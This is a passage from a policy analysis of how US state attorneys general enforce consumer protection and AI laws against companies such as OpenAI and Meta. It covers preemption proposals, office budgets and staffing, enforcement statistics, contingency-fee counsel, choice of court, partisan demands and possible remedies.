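The June draft would probably suspend California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both regulate how companies develop advanced models. It would probably not affect most state cases over ChatGPT, which rest on general laws against deception and unfairness. Some of the orders that states want would be harder to classify. If Florida used its consumer law to stop OpenAI from training new models, OpenAI could argue that the state was in effect regulating development.

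The trade could improve safety, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires outside audits, and twice-yearly federal audits could reveal more than the companies' own reports do. But the states would lose their powers immediately, while the value of the audits would depend on who conducted them and what happened when a company failed one. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times.

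Any bill not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' gains in the November elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard.

### Weiser's alternative

Weiser has defended Colorado's right to regulate AI, but he does not want fifty separate sets of rules. He thinks federal standards should mostly preempt state law and that state attorneys general should be able to enforce those standards. In June 2024, he, Polis and the sponsor of Colorado's law promised to revise it and said they hoped it would encourage a national framework.

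Congress could set one national standard for AI companies and let state attorneys general sue to enforce it. This would separate the question of who writes the rules from the question of who can sue when a company breaks them, which the preemption debate often combines. If a new administration lost interest in enforcing the standard, the fifty state attorneys general could still go to court. Congress already uses this arrangement for children's privacy. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 asked for the same enforcement power, but they also wanted Congress to leave state laws in place.

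Weiser's proposal does not protect states if a federal agency weakens the standard. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending rule in 2026, and an attorney general cannot enforce a prohibition that is no longer in the rule. If Congress had also preempted state lending laws, a state like Massachusetts would have had no law to use against a lender like Earnest. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the main duties into the statute, where only another act of Congress could remove them. It could also let state law apply again if the responsible agency repealed its rules or never issued any.

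## Staff, money and technical skill in state offices

Letting state AGs enforce a national AI standard, as Weiser proposes, would help only if their offices had the staff to do it. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* planned for 551 people and $194.6 million for consumer protection, down from 583 people and $213.2 million the year before. Congress later approved the total the agency had requested, so the plan is probably close to what the FTC has now.

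Comparable state figures are hard to find. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) lists 6,093 positions in the state's Department of Justice for 2026–27 and $691 million for legal services, but those totals include police work and lawyers who defend state agencies. Stempson (2018) writes in *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of a handbook on attorneys general, that consumer protection divisions have two to 45 people. Much of that passage reprints a 1996 guide, so the range may be decades old.

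In Maryland, a middling state, the legislature added a one-time $200,000 in fiscal 2026 to help the consumer division investigate ticket scalping, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). The FTC budgets about $353,000 per consumer protection employee, so at that rate the addition would not pay for one employee for a year.

Many small state teams cannot do the same work as one large federal team, even if they have as many people in total. The consumer divisions of the 50 states and the District of Columbia would together match the FTC's staff if they averaged 11 people, which is plausible. But a case against a large company takes about as much work whichever state brings it. A two-person division in a state of 600,000 people could not handle a case against OpenAI alone, even though it has about twice as many staff per resident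 as the FTC.

### New money and former federal lawyers

Some states have given their attorneys general more money. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that Illinois gave its AG's office $15.7 million (22%) more for fiscal 2026, and that Utah added $4.1 million a year to keep lawyers and hire more staff. In May 2026 California's Department of Justice asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 people for antitrust cases, citing reduced federal enforcement. Eichelberger (2026) reports that the plan would grow to 34 posts in 2027–28 and shrink to 23 two years later. These posts are temporary, which may make it harder to recruit experienced people.

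The three increases total about $24 million, only part of which is for consumer protection. Congress cut the FTC's budget by $42 million in fiscal 2026 alone.

States have also hired people who left the federal government. More than 10,000 federal lawyers, about one in five, left between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sees striking exodus of legal talent* (2026). Agencies hired only about 3,200 in the same period. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* cites estimates that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division lost at least 86 lawyers and economists, and the FTC around 60 lawyers. Eichelberger's *Antitrust attorneys opting for state AG work over FTC, DOJ, private bar* (2026) reports that some of them joined AGs' offices, attracted by more responsibility and a growing number of state cases.

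Most of the lost federal capacity has not moved to the states. Colorado's AG hired 22 former federal lawyers in a year. If all 24 Democratic AGs had done the same, they would have hired about 530, or one in twenty of the lawyers who left the federal government. Republican AGs have also hired former CFPB staff, according to States Newsroom's *State AGs expand consumer work as prices rise* (2026).

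The new hires know how to build a case, which small offices badly need, but they lose the powers of their old jobs. A former CFPB examiner who joins an AG's office, for example, can no longer inspect a national bank's lending model.

Former CFPB director Rohit Chopra has made a similar move. The Democratic Attorneys General Association hired him in 2025 to lead a group drafting consumer protection strategies that any state could use, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Blue State AGs Tap Rohit Chopra to Lead Consumer Protection Working Group* (2025). Governor Newsom has since appointed him to run California's new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which opened on 1 July 2026.

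Some of the new money also pays for lawsuits against the federal government. In late 2024, California set aside $25 million for its Department of Justice and other agencies to share for these lawsuits. Connecticut's AG, William Tong, told States Newsroom that without a federal partner his office probably doesn't get to cases "as fast as you want or as completely as you want."

### Whom states sue when they act alone

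*Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) provides the best evidence on how states use their consumer protection laws. The researchers collected every case under a general UDAP law that a state, the FTC or the CFPB resolved in 2014, including settlements, and found 798. Most state enforcers do not routinely publish these documents, so the researchers sent public records requests to every AG, and all of them replied.

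The table leaves out 16 cases that smaller groups of enforcers brought jointly. Its medians cover only companies and payments whose size the researchers could determine.

| Who brought the case | Cases | Median employees of companies sued | Median revenue of companies sued | Median compensation for consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 671 | 5 | $460,000 | $15,000 |
| FTC | 94 | 15 | $2 million | $5 million |
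| CFPB | 10 | 3,165 | $152 million | $21.2 million |
| 42 or more states together | 7 | 7,888 | $3 billion | $315 million |

When a state acted alone, it usually sued a small local business. About two-thirds of the companies whose location was known were based in the state that sued them. Only 47 of the 671 cases, or 7%, involved a company with more than 400 employees or more than $166 million in revenue. When states pursued large companies, they mostly did so in big groups, and four of the seven big group actions also had a federal partner. Federal withdrawal therefore removes help from the kind of case states most often use against large companies.

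The lawsuits that Florida and eight other states have filed separately against OpenAI are unusual by this standard. A more typical target would be a local car dealer or landlord that uses an AI scoring tool. States already sue businesses of that size, so in principle they could police many obscure AI products that federal agencies ignore.

State offices have difficulty finding out about cases of algorithmic harm. In the 11 states that brought many small cases, more than three-quarters of the settlements with compensation paid either consumers the state had named or people who had complained. People rejected by an algorithm, like Earnest's applicants, may not know they have anything to complain about.

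The study covers only one year and leaves out cases by local prosecutors, who are active in California. State enforcement also changed during the first Trump administration, when many states tried to make up for weaker federal enforcement, according to the abstract of a follow-up study in Public Citizen's *Widman article examines whether state agencies changed their UDAP enforcement*. Widman found in *Protecting Consumer Protection* that states' strategies did not closely follow party lines.

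### Trying a case, reading documents and testing a model

An AG needs different staff to argue a case in court, to investigate a company's records and to test an AI model. States are best prepared to argue in court, though few of their consumer cases reach trial. In 2014, only six of the 671 single-state cases ended in a court trial. States and the FTC lost just one of the 32 contested cases that a judge or agency decided, which suggests they chose cases carefully and settled the rest. An AG who lacks trial lawyers can hire some, as the states did against Live Nation.

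Investigating a large company is harder for a small office. Issuing a civil investigative demand takes little work, but staff then have to read what may be millions of pages and recognise the important ones. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 38 people for litigation technology and analysis within consumer protection, nearly as many as work in the largest state consumer division in Stempson's range.

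States get around this through the pyramid Dishman described, in which a few offices investigate for the rest. AI tools will probably make document review cheaper, which would help small offices most.

Testing is the weakest of the three, though a simple test of a chatbot needs no engineers. New Mexico's investigators posed as children on Meta's apps, and an attorney general's staff could do the same with ChatGPT. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 questions about self-harm, investigators who asked 1,000 questions would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and those who asked 3,000 would have a 95% chance. A small team could do that in a few weeks and would have its own evidence to show a judge.

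Tests for catastrophic risks are much harder. A state would need biologists and secure facilities to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and engineers with access to versions the public cannot use to find out whether a model tries to escape its developer's controls. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have published such a test of a frontier model.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested leading models under voluntary agreements with their developers. No state case appears to rely on its test results, and an AG cannot order it to run a test. A state that depended on the center would also lose its source of evidence if the administration told the center to stop testing.

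A few offices have some technical staff. In press releases on technology cases, the New York AG's office credits data scientists and technology analysts who work for it. California has considered a larger programme. The state's Department of Justice estimated that building up its AI expertise for Senate Bill 69 would take 28 staff and $7 million a year, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The FTC's privacy division has 71 people, so this would be a substantial team for one state. But the posts would be spread across several divisions, and the department still expected to need outside consultants to advise its own AI staff. It said it could not carry out the bill without extra money.

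States could share the cost of experts, perhaps through a national AI task force. The AGs of North Carolina and Utah, a Democrat and a Republican, launched it with OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) says the task force will identify emerging problems and develop safeguards for AI developers to follow. The Attorney General Alliance, a bipartisan nonprofit where AGs discuss policy and enforcement, is also a partner, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025).

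The task force does not appear to have published any safeguards or test results in its first year. Working with developers gives AGs access to people who understand the technology, but 42 AGs are investigating OpenAI, and a company should not help write the standard by which AGs judge it. Independent experts from universities would be better advisers in those cases.

AGs can also require outside testing in a settlement, as they did for Meta's age checks. The state then needs only enough expertise to choose a good test and understand the results. But this testing starts after a settlement, so it cannot help an AG decide whether to sue.

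### Hiring outside counsel

When an AG hires a private law firm, the state can pay by the hour or agree to a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the firm recovers. Under a contingency fee, the firm usually covers the cost of the case and gets no fee if it loses. This appeals to small states mainly because the legislature doesn't have to provide money in advance.

Some states limit these fees. Section 16.0155 of the Florida Statutes allows at most 25% of the first $10 million, with lower rates on larger amounts, down to 5% of anything above $25 million. A firm that won $200 million in damages could receive at most $13.5 million, or just under 7%. Florida also requires the AG to find in writing that the arrangement is cost-effective and in the public interest. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), California's highest court allowed contingency fees in a public nuisance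 case on condition that government lawyers kept control of the case.

Business groups object that private law firms choose which companies to target based on how much money those companies have. *Unfair Practices Unfair Enforcement* (2020), published by the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that contingency fee lawyers urge states to sue over conduct that agencies already regulate and to seek penalties out of proportion to the harm. It concedes that such cases are "the exception, not the rule".

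The 2014 data support both sides. Cox and colleagues found outside counsel in only ten of the 671 single-state cases, eight of them in Mississippi and Nevada, but they could count only lawyers named in the case documents. They grouped the states that relied on outside firms with two others that brought similar cases. In this group, the typical company sued had more than $4 billion in revenue, and the median recovery was $2.2 million, more than 100 times the median for all state cases. Small states were therefore suing companies that they would probably have left alone otherwise.

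But of the ten cases with outside counsel and two similar ones from South Carolina, only three ended with an order about the company's conduct, compared with 96% of all state cases. The study doesn't show that the fees caused the difference, since AGs may hire private firms mainly for cases about money. Still, a firm that earns a share of the payment has little reason to bargain for a safer product rather than more money.

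The Meta settlement suggests that an outside firm does less harm to the public's interests if it joins a coalition whose leaders have other priorities. The jurisdictions that hired Edelson got the same limits on Meta's apps as states that used their own lawyers.

Contingency fees are poorly suited to enforcing AI safety laws. A private firm that received 25% of the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 would earn $250,000, which would not cover the cost of a long dispute over a developer's safety tests. Private firms will probably prefer chatbot injury cases, where damages could be large. If a state wants to enforce a frontier safety law, it will have to pay for the lawyers itself.

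Staff lawyers can have a financial motive too. According to testimony published by CalMatters, about 60% of the California Department of Justice's budget comes from special funds, some of which hold settlement and enforcement money. In 44% of the 2014 state cases that brought in government money, some of it went into a continuing fund, often for consumer education or advocacy. Cox and colleagues found no sign that states won larger sums in these cases, so this worry has less support than the one about outside firms.

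### If a few large offices stepped back

Cox and colleagues sorted the states by how many cases they resolved, whom they sued and how often they led joint actions. Nine active states recovered 49% of the money in single-state cases and held 48% of the leadership positions in joint actions. Another 22 states together resolved about a tenth of the single-state cases. The District of Columbia, Kentucky, South Dakota and Tennessee resolved none that year.

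Size explains only part of this. Vermont and Iowa were among the nine most active states, while Virginia, the twelfth largest, hardly used its law. California resolved only two cases.

Other counts are similarly lopsided. In a 2019 study quoted by Open Casebook, Mattera and Baggaley collected more than 7,600 state AG cases since 2000, including 1,765 from Massachusetts and 1,128 from New York. They relied on announcements, so their count may overrepresent offices that publicise their work.

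If the leading offices did less, residents of the less active states would lose the most protection against large companies. Their AGs seldom sue such companies alone and often join cases that other offices have built. South Dakota is a likely example, since it resolved no cases in 2014 and accepted the federal deal with Live Nation after a week of trial.

The leading offices are also under the most pressure. Gibson Dunn reviewed 70 lawsuits involving attorneys general and the Trump administration and found that California led or co-led 32 of them, New York 21, Washington 19 and Massachusetts 15. Those offices must staff these cases while running consumer investigations that other states depend on.

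However, a new AG can change a state's position quickly. Kentucky, which had no cases in 2014, sued Character.AI in January 2026 and helped try the case against Meta. The District of Columbia sued RealPage before the Justice Department did. Republican AGs from mostly small states sued OpenAI without waiting for New York. This suggests that other offices could lead at least some AI cases if the largest ones withdrew.

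State attorneys general would have trouble replacing federal technical staff. A small state can copy another state's complaint against a chatbot company in weeks, but it cannot quickly hire people who can tell whether the company's safety tests are any good. Residents of every state could still sue under their state's law against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP). Private suits help people who know that a product has hurt them, but they do little about an undiscovered flaw in a lending model or a dangerous model that has not been released.

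## Conflicting demands and the choice of court

If more attorneys general hire the staff to pursue AI companies, each company will face more of them at once. Businesses complain that states impose different duties, that several enforcers punish the same conduct, and that states make contradictory demands. They often conflate these three complaints, but only the first is easy to document in AI.

Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures this year and cites a Stanford report that 150 became law in 2025. The resulting duties differ from state to state. New York, for example, will give large AI developers less time than California does to report most safety incidents. But two duties contradict each other only if obeying one means breaking the other, and a developer can obey both of these laws by meeting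 New York's deadline.

The closest AI example of repeated punishment involves RealPage's rent-setting software. The landlord Greystar settled with the Justice Department, nine states and private renters, but only the settlement with the renters compensated them, so Greystar did not pay the same penalty twice. OpenAI could pay several times for the same ChatGPT design if it loses the separate state suits, but it does not appear to have paid any state yet.

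### Missouri's questions about Donald Trump

The best candidate for a contradictory demand came from Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey (2025), who complained to Microsoft that chatbots were biased against President Trump. A free-speech group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to Bailey, three put Trump last, including Microsoft's Copilot, and one refused to answer. His office also sent letters to Google, Meta and OpenAI.

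Bailey argued that the companies might be misleading Missourians about their chatbots, which would break the state's consumer protection law. He asked whether Microsoft's algorithms had a "disparate effect" on anyone because of their political affiliation, and requested all documents on the training data and design behind the ranking. But he asked only for "voluntary compliance", so Microsoft did not have to answer. Missouri does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or any other result by early December 2026.

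Missouri's inquiry partly resembles Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which also covered unintended effects. The two would have conflicted if Colorado had required a company to adjust its model and Missouri had punished it for doing so. That was unlikely, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not to a chatbot's ranking of presidents. A company could have tested its lending model for racial disparities to satisfy Colorado and answered Missouri's questions about its chatbot separately. Colorado's law was repealed, so no company ever had to deal with both.

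A conflict is easier to imagine in hiring. Suppose an employer removes a variable from its model because it disadvantages Black applicants, and the change happens to lower Republicans' scores. Colorado's 2024 law would have encouraged the change, while Bailey's question implies that lowering Republicans' scores is suspect. But a rejected job applicant has not bought anything, and Missouri's law protects consumers from deceptive and unfair selling.

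The demands from Washington are harder to reconcile. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. Bailey complained, in effect, that the companies had not censored their chatbots enough. Both men are Republicans, so even officials of one party can make opposite demands of a company. However, neither imposed a rule on what a chatbot must say.

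State and federal law may also conflict in Colorado. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC's proposed policy statement suggests federal law may preempt even the lighter law that replaced the state's original one. That leaves companies unsure which duties will survive. They can probably obey both governments, because explaining a decision to a rejected applicant does not require them to deceive anyone.

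### What the patchwork costs

The most widely repeated cost estimate comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that favours free enterprise. It projected that the state's 2024 law would eliminate roughly 40,000 jobs by 2030. The estimate comes from *Unintended Costs*, a report by the institute's own staff (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025).

The institute assumed, without measuring compliance costs, that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and health care. It then used an economic model to estimate the effects. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If job losses are roughly proportional to costs, an increase of 0.1% instead of 1% would eliminate about 4,000 jobs.

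Other business groups have since used the institute's numbers. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites the figure of 40,000 jobs, and the Chamber has also run its own analysis of what similar rules would cost nationwide. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, warns of 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output. Those figures match the institute's separate estimate for technology companies, which put job losses at up to 30,359. The opinion piece also cites a report by the Colorado Chamber's foundation that companies of all sizes had rethought plans to invest in the state. That is plausible, since companies plan ahead, but the Colorado Chamber lobbies on business regulation.

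Even some critics of regulation doubt such numbers. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours they would need. A trade group for app developers told S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain", though it expects small businesses to suffer most.

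The worry about small businesses is the most convincing part of the case. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), another opinion piece, argues that large companies can absorb the cost of differing state rules while start-ups cannot. If complying with one more state's law takes $100,000 in legal fees, that is 5% of revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million and 0.005% for a company that earns $2 billion.

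This argument applies much better to some laws than others. The frontier safety laws in California and New York largely spare start-ups. Laws on hiring or lending software reach smaller companies, but legislatures can reduce the duplication. Under Colorado's replacement law, lenders and schools already subject to federal notice rules will automatically meet the state's disclosure requirements, according to the General Assembly's summary.

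### Do companies adopt one national practice?

Companies could avoid much of the cost of conflicting demands by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. The 1998 tobacco settlement is the clearest evidence that state action can produce a national practice. Cigarette makers settled with 46 states and accepted limits on advertising nationwide. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* observes that the agreement might as well have been a federal law. But the companies and states negotiated a national rule, so the settlement does not show that a company will voluntarily extend one state's rule to the whole country.

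The evidence in AI and social media is mixed. A developer can write one safety framework for both California and New York, and Earnest probably uses the same lending model everywhere. But Meta's new limits cover only the settling states, and LivCor's deal mostly covers nine states. Software companies can often tell where a user lives, which makes separate versions cheaper for them than for cigarette makers. So the strictest state is less likely to set a national rule than either side of the preemption debate tends to assume.

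### Where an attorney general can sue

Attorneys general often prefer their own state's courts, whose judges know the state's consumer law. Companies usually prefer federal court, where they may expect less local sympathy for the state and can sometimes combine similar cases before one judge.

A company can move a case from state to federal court only if federal courts have jurisdiction over it. The usual grounds are that the case raises a question of federal law, or that it is a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000. A suit under a state UDAP law normally does not raise a federal question. The second ground does not apply when a state sues, because a state is not legally a citizen of any state.

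The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 gave companies another argument. It let them move large class actions to federal court, along with "mass actions", in which 100 or more people propose to try their claims for money together. In 2011 Mississippi sued the makers of liquid crystal displays in state court for fixing prices and sought compensation for residents who had bought products containing the displays. The companies argued that the suit was a mass action because it would benefit far more than 100 people.

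The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics Corp.* (2014). Justice Sotomayor reasoned that only plaintiffs named in a lawsuit count under the act, and Mississippi was the only one. Counting unnamed buyers would have forced a judge to identify hundreds of thousands of people and work out whose claims exceeded $75,000. The case went back to state court.

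The ruling helps explain why Florida's complaint against OpenAI, now back in state court, left out federal claims. To stay in state court, an AG may have to give up useful federal claims, such as those under the children's privacy act.

If an AG sues in federal court, the case may be moved to a different judge. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407, a panel of federal judges can send similar lawsuits from around the country to one court for pretrial proceedings. This avoids questioning the same witnesses repeatedly, but it can leave a state waiting for slower private cases. The federal government's antitrust cases were already exempt, and in December 2022 Congress extended that exemption to the states. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), 52 AGs had endorsed the change.

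The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation held in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (2023) that the 2022 exemption protects only claims under federal antitrust law. Louisiana had used its own antitrust law to sue insulin makers and drug-benefit managers over prices, so the exemption did not stop the panel from sending the case to New Jersey. The panel did not wait for a ruling on Louisiana's request to return to state court, so the state had to pursue that request before a judge in New Jersey.

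| How the AG sues | Who controls the location |
|---|---|
| In state court, under state law, as the only plaintiff | Usually the AG |
| In federal court, under federal antitrust law | Usually the AG; the panel cannot move the case, though a judge still can |
| In federal court, under state antitrust law only | The panel can move the case |
| In federal court, under consumer or privacy law | The panel can move the case |

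An AG therefore has to choose the legal claims and the court together. State claims offer the best chance of staying in state court, but federal antitrust claims are safer if the case ends up in federal court. The 2022 law could help with a case about AI pricing software, but not with a chatbot case based on consumer protection. PYMNTS's *The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act* (2025) finds that AGs have not used the law in either of the extreme ways predicted when it was debated.

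### How companies choose their opponent

Companies also forum shop, seeking the court, regulator or state most likely to favour them. The most aggressive tactic is to sue first. States are generally immune from private suits in federal court, but *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows suits against the official who would enforce an unconstitutional law. xAI brought such suits to challenge Colorado's AI law and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

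The tactic works better if the company sues before the state does, because federal judges usually decline to interfere once a state has started its own enforcement case. It also works better against a new AI statute than against an old law on deception, which a company can rarely argue is unconstitutional as a whole. *Ex parte Young Redux* (2026) defends these suits as a way to keep governments within the law and examines how they fare after *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the U.S. Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not part of the lawsuit. So if xAI had won in Colorado, the order would probably have protected only xAI, although other companies could have cited the ruling in their own suits.

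A company can also settle early with a lenient enforcer, as Live Nation and RealPage did with the Justice Department. The settlement does not normally end other enforcers' claims, but the company can cite its terms as a benchmark when they demand more.

Such settlements often let a company deny wrongdoing, as Earnest, Pieces and Meta all did. Dishman explains that later plaintiffs then have no admission to use against the company. Allowing denials makes cases easier to settle, but the public may never learn whether the allegations were true. Other states can also be left without findings about how an AI model failed.

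Moving headquarters, which OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed, is a much weaker option because a state's consumer protection law applies to companies that sell to the state's residents, wherever their offices are.

### Why enforcers follow one another

Dishman distinguishes two practices that companies tend to lump together. "Piling on" is when several enforcers each insist on a separate penalty, making the total disproportionate to the misconduct. "Piggybacking" is when an enforcer joins or copies a case after another enforcer has done the expensive work.

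Multistate actions can magnify both habits. If a few leading AGs copy a federal or private case and then recruit the rest, one set of allegations can become dozens of claims, some of them from states that may have weaker laws or fewer injured residents than the leaders. Most of these cases settle, so usually no judge checks whether each state's claim would have succeeded alone.

The greater harm may come from the cases that nobody brings. Dishman cites a study by Choi and colleagues of investigations into companies that backdated executives' stock options. It found that as media attention grew, the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued more marginal backdating cases instead of more serious misconduct elsewhere. The eight suits filed against OpenAI on one day in October 2026 could have a similar effect if they take lawyers away from obscure scoring tools that no state has examined.

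Bringing a case after another enforcer has acted can also be useful. Dishman credits AGs' cases against Wall Street banks with prompting slower federal agencies to act after the financial crisis. Whether a second case adds anything depends on what the first one left undone. A state adds something if it seeks penalties after a federal settlement that included none, but it is probably wasting time if it demands the same product change again.

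### How partisan are these cases?

Contradictory demands will become more likely if Republican and Democratic AGs want different things from AI companies. Lemos and Young found good reasons to expect this. The number of Republican AGs rose from 12 in 1999 to 27 by 2018. The Republican Attorneys General Association raised $470,000 in 2002 and $16 million in 2014. The two parties' associations also dropped an informal agreement not to target each other's incumbents, and in 2017 they together spent about $10 million on a single race.

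However, partisanship depends heavily on whom the states are suing. Lemos and Young report research by the political scientist Paul Nolette, who found wide party splits in suits against federal agencies but mostly bipartisan coalitions against corporations. Colin Provost, another political scientist, found that the number of consumer groups in a state had a significant effect on whether its AG joined a consumer protection case, but the AG's party did not.

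Some of this cooperation may come from the wish to share in a settlement. The research is also old. In the Niskanen Center's *Can liberals stop Trump in the courts?*, Nolette describes AGs from the party out of power repeatedly forming partisan coalitions against the administration, but those are again suits against the federal government. The nearly unanimous Meta settlement and the bipartisan letters about chatbots and children fit the older finding about corporations.

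AGs of both parties can agree that a chatbot should not encourage a child to self-harm, but they are much less likely to agree on how it should describe a president. If more of them follow Bailey, companies may eventually face incompatible demands. The First Amendment would then give companies a strong defence, because a ranking of presidents is an opinion.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

**Joint investigations.** Dishman favours closer partnerships between state and federal enforcers. In 2012, state and federal officials formed a working group to investigate banks that had sold securities backed by bad mortgages. It settled with JPMorgan for $13 billion in 2013, and with Citigroup and Bank of America for a combined total of almost $24 billion in 2014. A joint investigation spares a company from producing the same documents many times and can prevent conflicting orders if it ends in a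 single agreement. But partnerships are voluntary and become harder to organise as more offices join. They also need a willing federal partner, which states no longer have for disparate-impact lending cases.

**Credit for earlier penalties.** In 2018 the Justice Department told its lawyers to consider what a company had already paid to other enforcers for the same misconduct. Suppose a fair total penalty is $100 million and the first enforcer settles for $10 million. If the other enforcers give full credit for that payment, they can still collect $90 million between them. This addresses duplicate penalties without letting a small settlement protect the company from further ones. But the policy binds only the department's lawyers, and there is no agreed way to calculate the fair total. Credit also cannot reconcile two orders that require different age checks.

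A stricter version would let the first case block later ones. Hawaii and New Mexico already do this to some extent, since a consumer who accepts compensation through the state cannot sue the company for the same conduct. Dishman warns that a general rule like this would reward whoever filed first and could leave people with too little compensation. Residents in most AG suits receive no notice and cannot opt out, unlike members of many private class actions.

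**Federal standards that states enforce** are what Weiser wants for AI. Of these remedies, only this one could remove differences between the duties that states impose, and only if Congress also displaced the states' own laws. Unless Congress made AGs coordinate, several could still sue over the same conduct or read a vague standard differently.

States have also used such powers sparingly. Chopra and Frotman (2025), who then ran the CFPB and its legal division, argue that the law letting AGs enforce federal consumer finance standards helps states reach conduct their own laws may miss. According to a CFPB summary, all fifty states had taken part in cases under that law, but there had been only about fifty actions in total, or fewer than four a year since 2010. States could enforce a national AI standard just as rarely.
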